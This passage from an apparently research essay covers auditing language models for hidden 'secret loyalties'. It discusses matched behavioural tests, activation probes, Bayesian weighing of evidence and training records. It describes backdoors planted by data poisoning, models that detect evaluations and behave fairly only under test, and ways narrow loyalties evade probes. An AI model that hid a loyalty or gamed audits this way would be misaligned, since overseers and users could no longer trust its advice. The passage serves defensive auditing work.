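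Average divergence would not have helped identify the loyal model. On ordinary text, it diverged from the original Qwen by 0.080 nats, slightly less than the reference model's 0.088.

The project also found that an innocent change of wording can have a larger effect than the condition. In a model with no loyalty, adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share of recommendations by up to 41.5 points. An auditor could easily introduce such a difference by accident. A prompt about a hospital might mention patient privacy while the matching prompt about a furniture designer does not, and a vendor known for privacy would seem to benefit from a loyalty to hospitals.

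Chance differences between training runs also cause false alarms. The researchers trained the reference model from three random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the random choices in training, and one model showed a significant condition even though nobody had put one in. Random error in the test could explain this, since five comparisons per model at the 5% level would give about a 54% chance of at least one false positive among three models if the comparisons were independent. But training can also give one model a real quirk that another lacks. An auditor can't retrain the suspect model from several seeds, but could train several clean models to see how large such quirks usually are.

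All these models came from one base model, one fictional market and three seeds, and the researchers did not train them to evade detection. Some test prompts also mentioned the industry in a different place than the training data did, which may have weakened the effect of mentioning it. The results are best taken as a warning about test design, and can't show how often real loyalties would work this way.

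### Conditions the auditor hasn't guessed

A model that picks the principal in 55% of decisions on average may favour it slightly everywhere. Or it may always pick the principal under a condition that holds in a tenth of decisions, and be fair in the rest. If the condition holds in only 1% of decisions, the average is 50.5%, and detecting that tilt would take about 78,400 decisions. An auditor who guessed the condition could instead test ten decisions that meet it, since a fair model would pick the principal in all ten less than 0.2% of the time.

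The auditor should look at results by subject as well as overall. Suppose 800 decisions cover 20 subjects, with 40 on each. If the principal wins all 40 decisions about sanctions and exactly half of the rest, its overall share is 52.5%, which is not statistically significant. But 40 wins out of 40 on one subject is very unlikely to be luck. Splitting the data creates more chances for false alarms, so any suspicious result needs a second test on new decisions about the same subject.

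This works only if some of the decisions meet the condition. A passphrase would almost certainly be missing from them, and a condition such as "a central bank is deciding whether to devalue its currency" could easily be missing too. Grok's searches sometimes depended on whether a question said "you" or "one", which few auditors would have thought to test.

The condition can even lie outside the prompt, such as whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task required. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than one trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the margin of error. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points.

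Readings from the model's activations had shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. An auditor who tested behaviour only with reasoning on would have dismissed these readings as a false alarm. However, Kaplan took them with reasoning off, when the behaviour also changed, so they don't show whether activations would reveal the problem with reasoning on. Nobody had installed a loyalty in this model, and a deliberate loyalty might respond differently to reasoning. But running a matched test in both settings takes little effort, and some users turn reasoning off to save time or money.

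### Models that recognise tests

A loyal model could also behave fairly because it recognises the test. Many models can tell tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones. The study did not measure whether models consider unprompted that they might be being tested, or whether they act on the answer.

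An auditor can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the probe on at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7. But on questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The test prompts differed from the ordinary ones in subject and style, so the probes may have detected those differences instead of a belief about being tested.

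Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal signs of test awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested from the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator refused to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

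Results for ordinary models may not apply to a model with a secret loyalty, because an attacker can train it to favour the principal only when it seems to be talking to real users. A matched test is partly protected against false alarms because the two versions of a decision look equally artificial. But if the model behaves fairly whenever a prompt looks like a test, it will answer both versions fairly and the test will miss the loyalty.

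The auditor can make this less likely by taking real requests from users, with their permission, and changing only the names. To check the disguise, the auditor can mix the altered prompts with unaltered requests and ask several models to pick out the tests, much as Li and colleagues did. An AUROC near 0.5 would be reassuring. The suspect model's answers deserve less trust, since it could pretend not to notice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

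Kaplan describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. An auditor with white-box access could make the same kind of adjustment to a suspect model and repeat the name swaps. If the model began to favour one party, the auditor would need to make the same adjustment to a clean model to check whether the adjustment itself had caused the change.

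## Weighing the probe result against the behavioural evidence

An auditor who has run a probe and a matched test has two results, either of which may be wrong. To combine them, the auditor needs to know how much each should change the original suspicion. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result | model is loyal) / P(result | model is clean).

It applies to the odds, which are the probability that the model is loyal divided by the probability that it is clean:

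odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio above 1 makes a hidden loyalty more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. Even a loyal-looking output can have a ratio below 1. In Lamerton and Roger's Petri audits, such outputs appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest loyal model and 70% of those with its clean original. If these rates are accurate, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, but 20 conversations per model are too few to establish that a loyal-looking output is evidence against a loyalty.

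### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. Before testing, the auditor puts the probability of a secret loyalty at 1% and thinks any such loyalty is equally likely to be narrow or broad. The auditor then runs a probe and a behavioural test. Each flags 80% of models with broad loyalties, 5% of models with narrow loyalties and 5% of clean models. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 such models.

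| Result | Narrow loyalty | Broad loyalty | Clean | Probability of a loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 500 | 500 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Probe negative | 475 | 100 | 94,050 | 0.61% |
| Probe positive | 25 | 400 | 4,950 | 7.9% |
| Both tests negative | 451 | 20 | 89,348 | 0.52% |
| Probe negative, behaviour positive | 24 | 80 | 4,703 | 2.2% |
| Both tests positive | 1 | 320 | 248 | 56% |

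The probe's average sensitivity is 42.5%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 42.5/5, or 8.5. A negative result has a ratio of 57.5/95, or about 0.61. A model that tests positive is still probably clean, because clean models outnumber loyal ones 99 to 1.

After both negative results, the correct figure is 0.52%. An auditor who applied the ratio of 0.61 twice, once for each result, would get 0.37%, which is too low. The second result lowers the figure less than the first because a loyalty that escapes the probe is probably narrow, so it will probably escape the behavioural test as well. About 96% of the loyal models that pass both tests have narrow loyalties.

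Both tests flag models with narrow loyalties exactly as often as they flag clean models, so passing them is no evidence against a narrow loyalty. The probability of a loyalty can't fall below about 0.5%, no matter how many tests like these the model passes.

### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has a reliable base rate for secret loyalties, so the 1% starting probability is a judgement. The next table changes only that probability and keeps the tests the same.

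| Before testing | Probe negative | Both tests negative | Probe positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.52% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 5.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 38% | 34% | 89% |

Two people can accept the same audit and still disagree about the model if they started with different estimates of how likely a hidden loyalty was. The auditor can publish a separate likelihood ratio for each kind of loyalty, so that readers can combine it with their own estimate for that kind. In this example, two negative results have a likelihood ratio of 0.04 for broad loyalties and 1 for narrow ones.

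Improving the tests' sensitivity helps most for the kind of loyalty they detect least often. If the auditor raised both tests' sensitivity to broad loyalties from 80% to 99%, the probability of a hidden loyalty after two negative results would fall from 0.52% to 0.50%. The same 19-point increase for narrow loyalties, from 5% to 24%, would lower it to 0.34%.

Reducing the false-positive rate mainly makes positive results more informative. If it fell from 5% to 1% and the sensitivities stayed the same, the probability of a hidden loyalty after a positive result would rise from 7.9% to 30%, but the probability after a negative one would barely change.

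The sensitivities are uncertain. If the 80% came from a trial on ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, and the probability after one negative probe result anywhere from 0.53% to 0.77%.

### Tests that fail together

Two negatives are less reassuring than they appear when the probe and the behavioural test miss the same loyalties, and two positives are weaker evidence when the same things cause false alarms in both. The 56% in the worked audit was calculated on the assumption that clean models that set off the probe are no more likely than other clean models to set off the behavioural test. But a model with a harmless preference for a well-known company might set off both. If half the clean models flagged by the probe also set off the behavioural test, the probability of a hidden loyalty after two positives would be only about 11%.

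The tests may also share tools. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the AI evaluators used on that model came from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In a loyalty audit, an insider could also have tampered with an evaluator from the same family. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier without weakening it enough for attack tests to detect. The agenda recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer of the system being tested.

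An auditor can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the investigation began because a user published conversations in which the model favoured a company. If the auditor started at 10% instead of 1% because of those conversations, they can't count the conversations again as a positive behavioural result, so the matched test needs new decisions.

### What to do with each combination

| Results | What could explain them | Next test | What the auditor can claim |
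|---|---|---|---|
| Probe negative, behaviour suspicious | A loyalty the probe can't read, an innocent preference, or a flaw in the matched test | Repeat the matched test on new decisions and on clean models, then run the probe on the prompts that showed the effect | If the effect recurs, the model favours this party in these decisions |
| Probe positive, behaviour clean | A dormant loyalty, harmless fine-tuning, ordinary knowledge of the principal, or a model that recognised the test | Run the probe on clean models with similar fine-tuning, then write decisions about the subjects that scored highest | The model's activations are unusual on these prompts |
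| Both negative | A clean model, or a loyalty outside the tests' reach | Use a source of evidence with different blind spots, such as training records | The tests found no loyalty of the kinds they can detect |
| Both positive | A loyalty, or one harmless quirk that sets off both tests | Look for the same quirk in clean models, and investigate how the developer trained this one | There are strong grounds for an investigation, but no proof that anyone intended the behaviour |
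| Probe score near the threshold | A weak signal, a harmless quirk or chance | Collect scores on new prompts and keep the threshold fixed | The probe result is inconclusive |

If the probe is positive but the behaviour looks normal, the probe result may still help the auditor decide what to test next. High scores on prompts about export licences, for example, would justify a matched test on that topic, with tools available and both with and without reasoning. If that test also finds nothing, the auditor should not describe the original probe result as a detected loyalty.

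### Why a negative probe doesn't cancel a behavioural effect

In the worked audit, a suspicious behavioural result and a negative probe give a 2.2% probability of a hidden loyalty. That figure is for a single alarm from a behavioural test that flags one clean model in twenty. The behavioural evidence is much stronger if the model keeps favouring one principal on new decisions and clean models don't.

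If 30% of loyal models would show such an effect but only 0.1% of clean ones would, the likelihood ratio is 300, and seeing the effect raises the probability of loyalty from 1% to about 75%. If the loyalty is narrow, the negative probe result leaves this figure unchanged, because the probe can't distinguish narrow loyalties from clean models. If the loyalty is broad, the negative result lowers the probability to about 39%. To bring it back to 1%, the probe would need a sensitivity of about 99.7% for the kind of loyalty in question, at the same false-positive rate. No probe for secret loyalties has a measured sensitivity close to that on loyalties it wasn't trained on.

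The 0.1% has to come from tests on clean models. A tiny p-value can't replace those tests, because it only rules out chance in how decisions were chosen and sampled. A clean model may have a real, repeatable preference, perhaps from news coverage or a quirk of its training. If 2% of clean models had an equally strong preference for some candidate like this one, the likelihood ratio would fall to 15 and the probability to about 13%.

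If a model advising a government reliably favours one supplier when only the suppliers' names change, the government has a reason to stop using it for procurement, whether or not anybody installed the preference. The recommendations are unfair even if a probe finds no hidden loyalty, though that result is relevant to explaining the preference.

### Using a score near the threshold

Reducing a probe's score to "positive" or "negative" throws information away. A score just below the threshold and one far below it both count as negative, but they deserve different weight. The auditor can instead calculate a likelihood ratio for the score itself:

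likelihood ratio at s = (how common scores near s are in loyal models) / (how common they are in clean models).

To continue the worked audit, suppose the scores of clean models follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Narrow loyalties don't change the scores, and broad loyalties raise them by 2.49 on average. A threshold of 1.64 then gives the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% sensitivity to broad loyalties as before. The ratio at a score of s is

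0.5 + 0.5e^(2.49s − 3.10).

| Score | Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a loyalty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | 0.52 | 0.53% |
| 1.24 | Negative | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 1.6 | Negative | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| 2 | Positive | 3.8 | 3.7% |
| 3 | Positive | 40 | 29% |

A score of 1.6 makes a loyalty more likely, even though it counts as a negative result. A score of 2 counts as positive, but it is weaker evidence than the average positive, to which the 7.9% applies. The auditor should use either the score or the verdict, and not multiply their ratios together, because both come from the same measurement.

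Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and the ratio for an extreme score depends heavily on the curve's tails. A rougher method is to count the reference models in a band of scores. If 6 of 20 loyal models and 3 of 60 clean ones score between 1.5 and 2.5, the ratio for that band is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. With so few models, a standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 22. The auditor should choose the bands before seeing the suspect's score, because a band chosen afterwards can easily make the result look stronger.

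### Are there few enough principals to test them all?

One argument for optimism, made in May 2026, is that auditors can test for every plausible principal, since there are only about 25 high-priority ones and up to 2,000 lower-priority insiders. Auditors can also use each principal's interests to decide what to test. For instance, loyalty to a head of state would probably show up in advice about sanctions or disputed territory.

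The list is short enough for a first screening, but the results need careful handling. With a false-positive rate of 5% per candidate, 25 independent tests will produce at least one false alarm on

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

of clean models. With 2,000 candidates, a typical clean model would set off about 100 alarms.

One positive result among 25 tests is therefore unremarkable. Suppose the auditor divides the initial 1% probability of a loyalty equally among the candidates, giving each 0.04%, and each test has the average sensitivity of 42.5%. If exactly one test is positive, the probability that the model is loyal to that candidate rises to 0.34%. But the 24 negative results lower the probabilities for the other candidates, so the overall probability of a loyalty falls to 0.92%, slightly lower than before the audit.

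A second round of testing solves much of this problem. A positive result from a follow-up test with a likelihood ratio of 300 would raise the probability for the flagged candidate from 0.34% to about 51%. If the follow-up flags 0.1% of clean models, independently of the first test, about one clean model in 800 will fail both rounds for some candidate on the list of 25. With 2,000 candidates, about one clean model in ten will, so the longer list needs a stricter follow-up or a third round.

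False alarms may also come in groups. A model with a favourable view of one country might fail the tests for several of its officials. A real loyalty can also extend beyond its principal. In the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without negative examples, the unintended activations were concentrated on politicians similar to the principal in their politics. Several related alarms may therefore point to a party or a government, even if the auditor listed only individuals.

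A bigger difficulty is that a list of principals leaves the activation condition unknown. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of principal and condition, but warn that this would be impractical even for a moderately broad set. At 20 conversations per combination, 25 principals and 100 conditions would take 50,000 conversations, and 2,000 principals with the same conditions would take 4 million. They recommend ranking the candidates by threat and removing near-duplicate conditions.

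The researchers repeated their audits of the loyal 7B model with four other politicians in place of the principal. When the auditor knew the activation condition, the static techniques produced detections 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others, and three of Petri's four scores also separated the true principal from the rest. When the auditor knew only the name, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference. An auditor working through a list of names would usually not know the condition, and could test the right name without detecting the loyalty.

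An auditor can guess what a president wants, but may have no idea what would benefit a low-priority insider, such as a particular engineer. The model also needs some way to recognise the engineer. If it knew far more about one obscure employee than about that person's colleagues, this might be a useful clue, though no one seems to have tested this on a loyal model.

Auditors should therefore test named candidates, but the argument gives much less reason to expect that they will find most loyalties. The length of the candidate list doesn't indicate how many conditions there are or how sensitive the tests are to narrow loyalties.

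### Evidence from training data and records

Training records are especially valuable when the probe and the behavioural tests have both found nothing, because the records may reveal loyalties that both miss. Suppose a check of the records would find signs of tampering for 40% of models with a hidden loyalty, whether narrow or broad, and would wrongly flag 2% of clean models. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a hidden loyalty in the worked audit falls from 0.52% to 0.32%. A negative result from a third test with the same blind spots as the probe would lower it only to 0.51%.

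Banerjee and Aarne say that useful records of the data would include the source and date of each item, every filter or change applied to it and, for synthetic data, which model generated it. Useful records of the model would include versions saved throughout training, who approved each release, and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. Comparing hashes can confirm that users receive the model the developer approved. Hashes are much less useful during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly.

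Banerjee and Aarne recommend running black-box and white-box tests on every saved version of the model. If a probe's score jumped between two consecutive versions, the auditor could concentrate on the data used in between. With 1,000 evenly spaced versions, that would be about 0.1% of the training data. However, saving everything needed to check each training step would take enormous storage, and nobody has a practical solution yet.

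Finding no suspicious training data is weaker evidence against a hidden loyalty than it might seem. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, can install a simple backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A loyalty would probably take more data than a simple backdoor, but attackers can also use text that looks harmless. According to Banerjee and Aarne, one such method evades even defenders who know exactly what the attack is for. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that an attacker could split the poisoning across several stages of training, so that each stage looks innocent on its own.

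Records can also help show whether someone installed the behaviour on purpose. An unexplained change to the weights, made from one employee's account shortly before release, would be evidence about whether someone tampered with the model and who did it. But the people most able to install a loyalty may also control the records. The same research agenda recommends that controls on access to training systems apply to executives too.

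### How developers combine the evidence

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, shows in detail how a developer combines different kinds of evidence. It considers separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. To assess the likelihood of an attempt, it draws on an alignment audit, early use inside the company, monitoring of training data, experience with earlier models and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

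Anthropic describes these sources as "often independent", and some evidently are. It doesn't train models directly against its audits or its deployment monitors, much as a tester keeps some loyalties out of a probe's training data. But a single fault can affect several sources. In about 8% of episodes in one stage of training, a technical error gave the code that scored the model access to the model's private reasoning. Anthropic thinks this may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. If so, the error could have weakened both the monitoring of the model's reasoning and the audit, which relies partly on the model inadvertently revealing what it is hiding.

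The report also distinguishes coherent misalignment, which influences most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only on rare inputs. This resembles the difference between broad and narrow loyalties. Anthropic considers its alignment audits less informative about narrow, context-dependent problems, which is similar to the worked audit's conclusion. For those problems, Anthropic relies more on internal use and monitoring.

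Anthropic's case against coherent misalignment rests partly on its models being bad at keeping secrets. All its recent models eventually revealed a password when an AI investigator questioned them at length. This is weak evidence against secret loyalties, because the password was in the prompt, and Anthropic says that may make a secret harder to keep than one learned in training. Lamerton and Roger's models were far smaller, yet they revealed nothing the researchers could verify until the auditor knew the principal's name.

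Experience with earlier models is also less relevant to loyalties than to accidental misalignment. If similar training has caused no serious problems before, it may well cause none this time, but that inference fails if someone has tampered with the new model. Anthropic acknowledges that data poisoning could make a model very different from its predecessors and says it can't definitively rule this out. White-box evidence plays a small part in its argument, though Anthropic is reassured by what it calls a "limited amount" of such work on recent models.

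Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview's activations, then examined what happened when it suppressed them. Auditors could use the same approach for loyalty by finding an internal signal linked to a principal, then checking whether changing it alters the model's choices.

None of this tests for loyalty to a named actor. The *Alignment Risk Update* covers six ways a model might cause harm on its own initiative, including sabotaging safety research and poisoning the data of future models. Serving an outside principal is not one of them, and the report excludes intentional misuse. Anthropic's June 2026 summary of its alignment results for Claude Sonnet 5 highlights adherence to the company's constitution, risky behaviour that the model initiates, and resistance to misuse. Loyalty to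 one company could leave averages like these almost unchanged.

The closest published test concerns favouritism towards Claude itself. Anthropic checked whether models rated a transcript more highly when told that Claude had written it (*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card). The bias was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for some other models. An auditor could adapt this matched test by attributing the same policy proposal or business plan to different candidate principals.

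Developers may run loyalty tests that they don't publish. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers test for loyalty to specific principals in their internal safety audits. Publishing the list of candidate principals and the tests' measured sensitivities would let outsiders judge the results, but publishing every prompt would help an attacker train a model to pass.

Combining evidence by judgement alone is risky even for experts. In the sandbagging exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, the blue team had both behavioural results and probe scores, but its final verdicts were worse than verdicts based on the probes alone would have been. If the team had written down likelihood ratios before seeing the probe scores, it would have had to decide in advance how much weight to give them, though the tests themselves would have been no more accurate.

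### Reporting a negative result

Auditors could write "We found no secret loyalty" after asking 30 questions or after investigating for a year, so a useful report states what they tested and what they could have found. In 2025, Anthropic summarised tests on its own and another developer's models with the sentence "No model we tested was egregiously misaligned". This limits the claim to the models tested, and the company immediately added that all of them had behaved in concerning ways in simulations. But the sentence doesn't show how often the tests would have caught an egregiously misaligned model.

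The coverage of behavioural evidence needs the same care. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three incidents. The search had left out a set of relevant transcripts, and a later scan of those found a fourth. A claim that there were only three incidents would have been wrong even if the first search had found every incident in the transcripts it covered.

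A report on a loyalty audit should also avoid the word "clean", which suggests that the auditors have ruled out every loyalty. With the invented sensitivities from the worked audit, it could read as follows:

The auditors tested version 3.2 of the model, with its standard system prompt, for loyalty to 25 named principals. They used a probe and a matched behavioural test with 1,550 decisions per principal, and neither found evidence of a loyalty. In trials on other models, each method, applied to the full list of principals, flagged 16 of 20 models with broad loyalties, 1 of 20 with narrow loyalties and 3 of 60 clean models. The audit results are therefore good evidence against a broad loyalty similar to those in the trials, but almost no evidence against a narrow one. A reader who previously thought there was a 1% chance of a loyalty, equally likely to be narrow or broad, should now put it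 at about 0.5%, with nearly all of the remaining risk coming from narrow loyalties. The audit did not cover other principals, languages other than English, long tasks with tools, or activation conditions missing from the test prompts. The auditors had no access to the training data or to records of who changed the model, and their findings apply only to this version.
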